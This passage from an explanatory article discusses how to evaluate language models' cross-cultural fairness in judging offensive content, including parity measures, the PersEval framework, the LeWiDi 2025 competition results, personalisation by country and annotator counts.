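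| Answers replaced by coin tosses | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Parity for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Half | 70% | 61% | 0.87 |
| All | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The model is now less accurate for every group, but its parity is perfect. Lowest group accuracy shows the decline, falling from 72% to 50%. Parity is still useful alongside the accuracies, since it summarises how unequal they are.

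Both measures are unreliable when there are many small groups. NormAd-ETI, which Ki and colleagues used, has about 35 stories for each of its 75 countries. A model with an 80% chance of being right on each story would typically score about 63% for its worst country and 94% for its best through luck alone, so its parity for the worst country would be about 0.67. Combining countries into larger groups, as Ki and colleagues did, reduces this problem but hides differences within the groups.

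Their own remedy was to have two AI models debate each story, with a third as judge if they still disagreed. The debates improved both accuracy and parity. In one pairing, accuracy reached 79.7%, compared with 63.7% and 68.9% for the two models alone. But the judge was a larger model that scored 79.2% alone, so a developer who could run it had little reason to hold the debate. These models are now old, and their scores include the confusing "neither" items that a later audit found in NormAd-ETI.

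### Testing on people the model hasn't met

A test that uses the same annotators for training and testing can also overstate how well a model will work, since a real product mostly serves people who never labelled anything. The PersEval framework (Lo, Casola and colleagues, *PERSEVAL*, 2025) therefore separates the annotators who supply training data from the users on whom researchers test the model. It reports averages over users, texts and traits alongside an overall score, so that a few people with thousands of labels can't dominate the result.

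Lo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, different kinds of information about each test user. The table shows its overall F1 scores on four English datasets.

| What the model knew about the user | Irony | Abuse about Brexit | Hate speech | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.529 | 0.502 | 0.593 | 0.290 |
| Traits such as age or nationality | 0.484 | 0.527 | 0.515 | 0.298 |
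| Five of the user's own labels | 0.546 | 0.330 | 0.626 | 0.355 |

Using a person's labels on other texts improved the predictions on three of the datasets, and helped more than using the person's traits. On the fourth, which had only six annotators, using those labels made the predictions much worse. Using traits made the predictions worse on irony and hate speech.

The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organised supports the same conclusion. In 2025, fifteen teams predicted how people had judged sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the distribution of answers, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks. It gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. These labels greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information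 made almost no difference.

Even the winning system often failed to predict individual annotators' answers. In the irony data, which covered 506 annotators and nine languages, it got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that rule. All the annotators in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well the systems could predict new annotators' answers.

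One of the teams then checked whether its choice of model depended on the measure. In *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) built five versions of their model that differed in how they represented annotators. On sarcasm, one version had the smallest average error, another the best F1 score and a third the best ROC AUC, so a developer would have chosen a different model with each measure.

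The differences were small, though, and some of the reordering may be due to chance. On irony, the version that did best on every measure in the team's own evaluation had the highest error of the five on the competition's test data (35.3% against 32.2% for the best). Sarumi and colleagues are right that researchers should choose a measure to suit the purpose, but researchers should also check whether the same version wins on new data. A moderation company can choose a measure more easily than a researcher can. If the company has to keep or remove each post, it needs to know how many people in each group would object to its decisions, however well the model predicts percentages.

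### Fitting the answer to the user

A model that gives people from different cultures different answers escapes the limit on a single answer, because no one answer has to match both labellings. But it will sometimes guess the user's country wrongly. Suppose that A and B disagree on 26% of posts, and the model identifies a user's country correctly with probability c. A wrong guess matters only on disputed posts, so the user gets their own country's label with a probability of

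1 − 0.26 × (1 − c)

If the model guesses correctly which standard a person holds 90% of the time, people get the answer they want on 97.4% of posts on average. Giving everyone the same answer can achieve at most 87% for both groups equally. Any guess better than a coin toss improves on that average, but the model may guess wrong for the same people every time. If it guesses from location, it will apply A's standard to everyone from B who lives in A, and they will get the answer they want on only 74% of posts.

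Identifying the country correctly doesn't prevent stereotyping, because people within a country also disagree. A model that assumes Singaporeans are offended by a joke is wrong about a Singaporean who finds it harmless. Models are also poor at using such information. Naming a country didn't help GPT-4 match CREHate's labels, and Mehrotra and colleagues found that telling models to answer as a person with given traits was the least predictable of their prompts, sometimes pushing answers in the wrong direction. With this kind of prompt, GPT-5.2's confidence interval for a group's average offensiveness rating included the real average only 13% of the time.

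Conventions are easier to adapt to than opinions. When Ki and colleagues added the relevant etiquette rule to the question, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 79.2%, although the ambiguous "neither" items exaggerate that gain. A chatbot can apply a rule about shoes in the house without assuming anything about the visitor's personality. For opinions, the evidence from PersEval and the 2025 competition favours learning from what a user has already said, with their permission, over guessing from nationality. A chatbot can also avoid guessing a user's identity by asking which country a question concerns, or by explaining that people disagree and describing both views.

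Adapting to the user is less suitable when the answer affects other people. Lo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on white supremacists' judgements of hate speech, which might suit those users but would harm the people they attack. A website could hide a disputed joke from readers in country B and leave it visible in country A. But if a post insults a particular person, hiding it from that person doesn't stop everyone else from reading it. The website then needs one decision for all readers, and the objections to letting a group decide for all its members still apply.

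### How many annotators this takes

The number of annotators needed to identify a group's majority label depends mainly on how divided the group is. The table shows how many randomly chosen annotators are needed for their majority to match the whole group's at least 95% of the time.

| Share of the group that holds the majority view | Annotators needed per item |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
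| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | About 65 |

Fifteen annotators from each of five countries would produce 118,500 labels for CREHate's 1,580 posts, about three times as many as Lee and colleagues collected. Starting with five annotators per country and adding ten more per country only for the 400 most divided posts would take 59,500 labels. Balancing for other traits quickly raises the number of annotators needed. Five countries, two genders and three age groups make 30 combinations, so even three people for each would mean 90 labels per post. Saakyan and colleagues' eight datasets range from one rater per item to 742, but the one with 742 has only 66 items.

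Measuring a model's overall agreement with a group takes far fewer labels than finding the group's answer to every item. A team could ask 400 people from country B to judge one randomly chosen post each, and count how often the model gives the same answer. The result would be accurate to within about five percentage points. It would measure agreement with individuals rather than with the country's majority, and it wouldn't show which posts cause the disagreement. But ten countries would need only 4,000 labels, a tenth of what CREHate needed for five, so a team with little money could do it.
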